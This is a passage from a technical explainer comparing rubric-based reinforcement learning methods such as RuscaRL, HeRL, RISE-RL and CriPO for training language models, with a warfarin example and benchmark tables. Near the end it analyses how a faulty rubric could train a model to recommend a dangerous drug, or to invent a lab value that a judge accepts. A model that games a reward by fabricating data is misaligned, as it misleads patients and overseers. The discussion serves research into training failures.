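| Four that pass only D | 0.25 | −0.90 | −0.89 |

(HeRL adds 5 per cent of the improvement to the original answer's reward, which raises it from 0.75 to 0.76.)

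Unlike RuscaRL, HeRL leaves the failed answer and the missed criteria in the prompt when it calculates the update for the revision. Training therefore makes the warning more likely when the prompt includes a request for it. The patient's prompt has no such request, so the model will warn real patients only if this learning carries over to ordinary prompts.

Zhang and colleagues support their method with a theorem that the fewer criteria the answers miss, the closer the gradient is to an "ideal" one. But their ideal reward gives every answer full marks, and a constant reward has a gradient of zero, so the theorem limits how large the gradient can be without showing that it points in a better direction.

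HarnessRL tests its hints before using them. A hint can state the criterion, show a good and a bad answer, or describe what the previous group lacked. Wang, Lin and colleagues require a hint to raise the average score by at least 10.2 points out of 100, to guard against luck, and by no more than 28.0. In the example, C carries a quarter of the weight. If the hint leads four of the eight answers to give the warning, the average rises by 12.5 points and HarnessRL accepts the hint. If only three give it, the average rises by 9.4 points and HarnessRL rejects the hint.

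This threshold is a problem for longer rubrics. The median rubric in HarnessRL's training data has ten criteria. If they have equal weight, correcting one omission in all eight answers adds only 10 points, so HarnessRL would reject the hint unless it also improved something else. HarnessRL also allows a loss of up to 10.2 points when it withdraws a hint, so with the same rubric it could withdraw the hint even if the model then stopped meeting the criterion altogether.

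### When the help disappears

*CriPO* objects to both RuscaRL and HeRL that a model trained with hints must later answer without them. Each token depends on the tokens before it, and a hint influences the answer from the first word. Without the hint, the model may begin by recommending ibuprofen, and it has had little practice at continuing safely from there.

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw signs of the problem when they trained two models with RuscaRL. Rewards collapsed at about step 100, when the schedule removed most of the criteria from the prompt, and had only partly recovered by step 500. Some of this fall was inevitable, because it is easier to meet criteria that are in the prompt. Scores without the rubric in the prompt are a fairer test, and on a creative writing benchmark, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 64.9 before training, 42.8 after RuscaRL and 64.9 after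 ordinary training with rubrics.

In other comparisons, RuscaRL beat GRPO by 2.1 points in *CriPO*'s tests on Qwen3-4B and by 3.0 points in tests by Wang, Lin and colleagues. Hou and colleagues penalised drift from the original model in RuscaRL but not in ordinary training, which may explain part of their result. The mismatch is a risk, but it doesn't always outweigh the benefit of the hints.

Hints may also teach the model to satisfy a particular rubric without improving its answers in general. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this with a 4-billion-parameter model. They compared pairs of answers at the end of training and measured scores on new prompts of the same kind and on five other benchmarks. AMARIS, one of the methods they compared, rewrites the rubric but gives no hints.

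| Method | Pairs with equal low rewards | Pairs with equal high rewards | Score on similar prompts | Score on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.0% | 15.6% | 57.8 | 43.9 |
| RuscaRL | 10.0% | 17.1% | 60.8 | 44.3 |
| AMARIS | 13.3% | 13.0% | 60.9 | 46.5 |
| HarnessRL | 10.5% | 13.4% | 64.5 | 49.8 |

RuscaRL gained 3.0 points on similar prompts but only 0.4 on the other benchmarks. It left the smallest share of pairs with equal low rewards, but across twelve training methods and variants, that share barely correlated with either score. Reducing shared failures on the training rubric therefore does not necessarily produce a better model.

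### Choosing criteria by how often they fail

RISE-RL, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, selects criteria by failure instead of spread. The priority of criterion *k* is its weight times the number of answers that fail it:

$$\text{priority}_k = w_k \sum_{i=1}^{G}(1 - x_{ik})$$

where *x_ik* is 1 if answer *i* passes and 0 if it fails. With equal weights of 1, the four criteria rank very differently from before.

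| Criterion | Spread | Answers that fail | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dose) | 0.50 | 4 | 4 |
| B (symptoms) | 0.33 | 7 | 7 |
| C (bleeding warning) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| D (plain language) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A ranking by spread ties C and D for last place, whereas RISE-RL puts C first and ignores D.

1. It adds the criteria with the highest priority, at most five, to the prompt and samples eight more answers.
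2. The judge scores these answers on the whole rubric, and RISE-RL keeps those that beat the average of the original group.
3. RISE-RL takes the criteria out of the prompt again and computes the probability *p* of each token in the answers it kept.
4. It trains the model on those tokens with the loss −log(*p*/(*p* + 0.1)).

The gradient of this loss is 0.1/(*p* + 0.1) times that of ordinary supervised learning. A token with a probability of 0.01 gets 91 per cent of a supervised update, while one at 0.90 gets 10 per cent. Training therefore concentrates on what the model would not have written without help, such as the beginning of the warning. The guided answers have their own loss, so, unlike HeRL's revision, they do not alter the advantages of the original eight answers.

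Hou and colleagues compared three ways of choosing five criteria for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. With RISE-RL, the model averaged 63.10 on two benchmarks, 3.57 points more than with random selection and 2.64 points more than with selection by weight alone. Most of the difference came from GPQA-Diamond, which has only 198 questions. Repeated tests of the same RISE-RL model on that benchmark varied by about 2.5 points. The researchers did not test selection by failure rate alone or by spread.

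Ordinary rubric training without hints averaged 61.1 on the same two benchmarks, more than either alternative. Badly chosen hints may therefore be worse than none. Keeping hints too long can also remove most of their benefit. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on health questions averaged 70.9 without hints, 73.1 when the hints stopped after step 60, and 71.1 when they continued throughout.

One of the health questions resembles the warfarin example. A woman almost 36 weeks pregnant asks whether she can drive to Lake Tahoe, which is about 2,000 feet higher than her home. One criterion is that the answer should say it is no substitute for personal medical advice and tell her to consult her obstetric provider before she travels. All eight answers from the untrained model failed this criterion. After 300 training steps, five of eight answers still failed with ordinary training, and none failed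 with RISE-RL.

Hou and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, and the average improvement was smaller. On 16 health questions, they identified 230 criteria that the untrained model met in at most two of its eight answers. After 300 steps, the pass rate on these criteria was 25.9 per cent with ordinary training and 33.1 per cent with RISE-RL, so the model trained with RISE-RL still failed them about two thirds of the time.

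### Teaching without comparing answers

CriPO does not need the model to write an answer that contains the warning. Like *RuACT*, it uses distillation, with the same model as both teacher and student. The student's prompt contains only the patient's question. The teacher's prompt also contains the student's finished answer, the criteria that no answer met, and an instruction to revise the answer to meet them.

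The teacher does not actually write a revision. At each position *t* in the student's answer, CriPO computes the probability of every possible next token *v* under both prompts and measures how far apart they are:

$$d_t = \sum_v p^{T}_t(v)\,\log\frac{p^{T}_t(v)}{p^{S}_t(v)}$$

This is the *forward KL divergence* of the teacher's probabilities *p*^T from the student's probabilities *p*^S. It is zero where the two agree and large where the teacher gives a high probability to a token and the student gives it almost none.

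Suppose that, where the answer turns to painkillers, the teacher gives "Avoid" a probability of 0.50 and the student gives it 0.01. The push on the raw score of "Avoid" is the difference, 0.49, even though the student would hardly ever write the word. If the divergence ran in the other direction, the push would scale with the student's probability and would be only about 0.05, assuming the remaining probability is on a single other token.

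Reversing the divergence lowered the model's score on RaR-Medicine, a set of medical questions, from 63.1 to 52.5. But a version that estimated the reversed divergence from sampled tokens scored 64.9, with answers twice as long, so the size of this push can't be the whole explanation.

Most tokens in the answer are unrelated to the missing warning, and small differences on those tokens mostly reflect the changed prompt. CriPO therefore trains only on the smallest set of tokens that accounts for 95 per cent of the total divergence. That set was about a third of the tokens in the first batch of medical training. Without the filter, the RaR-Medicine score was 58.3.

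CriPO applies this loss only to the best answer in each group, which needs the fewest changes, and includes at most three unmet criteria. When the researchers used the worst answer instead, the model's answers grew so long that training ran out of memory.

CriPO adds the distillation loss to GRPO's loss, with a weight proportional to the share of answers whose advantage is zero or more. In the original warfarin group, four of the eight answers qualify. Once all eight pass A, B and D and omit only the warning, every advantage is zero, so all eight qualify and the weight doubles. The distillation loss therefore has its largest weight when GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, although CriPO phases it out over the last quarter of training.

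The table shows average scores on five medical and scientific benchmarks, with training times averaged over both models and both subjects.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4 | 64.2 | – |
| Supervised learning | 50.3 | 58.8 | – |
| Distillation of the whole rubric, without GRPO | 54.4 | 60.1 | – |
| GRPO | 61.2 | 69.1 | 17.4 |
| RuscaRL | 62.6 | 71.2 | 27.5 |
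| HeRL | 63.0 | 70.7 | 29.7 |
| CriPO | 64.1 | 72.4 | 18.6 |

CriPO beat GRPO by 3.3 points on Qwen3-4B and took about 7 per cent more training time. Only part of this gain comes from teaching unmet criteria, because CriPO also protects criteria that GRPO suppresses. When a different judge scored the answers, distillation raised GRPO's average from 60.0 to 62.1, and protecting suppressed criteria raised it to 63.6.

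Supervised learning and distillation alone made both models worse on average. In Direct Reasoning Optimization, supervised training on reference answers also did not improve answers overall. Supervised learning and distillation can provide a signal where GRPO has none, but they seem to work better alongside reinforcement learning than in place of it.

Training only slightly reduced the number of criteria that no answer met. On test prompts, GRPO reduced the share of Qwen3-4B's groups with at least one such criterion by 3.8 percentage points in medicine and 6.0 in science. Distillation reduced it by a further 2.8 and 5.5 points. The average number of such criteria fell from 3.01 to 2.85 in medicine and from 2.19 to 2.00 in science. With the criteria in its prompt, the same model could meet more than 60 per cent of those it had missed, so most of this ability did not carry over to prompts without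 them.

### Why reweighting prompts is not enough

HarnessRL samples some prompts less often and gives each draw of them more weight in the update. If the training set has *N* prompts and HarnessRL draws prompt *i* with probability *p_i*, the weight is 1/(*N p_i*). The expected contribution of a prompt whose update is *g_i* is then

$$p_i \times \frac{1}{N p_i} \times g_i = \frac{g_i}{N}$$

On average, this is the same as drawing every prompt equally often, so HarnessRL can sample mastered prompts less without changing what training aims for. But if all eight answers omit the warning and otherwise score the same, *g_i* is zero whatever the weight.

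The weights also can't ensure that training samples a rare success. At a pass rate of 1 per cent, HarnessRL's lowest sampling rate reduces ten visits to about 1.7 and cuts the chance of getting at least one group with a success from 55 to 13 per cent. The weights would make a success count about six times as much, which keeps the average correct, but most training runs would never sample one.

### Criteria that no answer should meet

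These methods assume that the model should learn to meet a criterion every answer fails, but sometimes the criterion is wrong. Suppose the developer reuses a rubric written for a patient who takes no other medicines, and one criterion reads "Recommends ibuprofen and gives its maximum dose". Eight careful answers to the patient on warfarin would all fail it. In ordinary GRPO this does no harm, because all eight answers get the same score on that criterion. But RuscaRL could put the criterion in the prompt, RISE-RL would give it high priority, and CriPO would train the model to recommend ibuprofen, which is dangerous with warfarin.

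The checks in these methods would not reliably prevent this. RISE-RL keeps guided answers that earn a higher reward, and HarnessRL keeps hints that raise the average reward, but both calculate the reward with the same faulty rubric. In one real case, RLER deleted the three criteria that wrongly assumed the clip about photons was funny. A method that targets shared failures would have pushed the model towards the wrong label.

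A criterion can also require something the model can't honestly provide. If it calls for the patient's latest blood-clotting result and the prompt doesn't include one, the model can comply only by inventing a number. HarnessRL would reject a hint that left the average reward unchanged, but if the judge accepted the invented number, the hint would look successful.

Even sound criteria can hurt a model that learns them too narrowly. When *CriPO* gave the teacher the full rubric instead of only the unmet criteria, the score on RaR-Medicine fell only from 63.1 to 62.1, but the score on HealthBench, whose rubrics the model had not trained on, fell from 65.6 to 60.2.

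A person should therefore check a criterion before the developer trains the model to meet it, but there are too many to check them all. *CriPO*'s medical training set has 15,658 prompts. If about 80 per cent of them each have three criteria that no answer meets, there are some 38,000 criteria to check, which would take over 600 hours at one minute each. A physician could start with criteria, such as C, that carry the most weight or concern dangerous medicines. The developer could leave the rest to ordinary GRPO.
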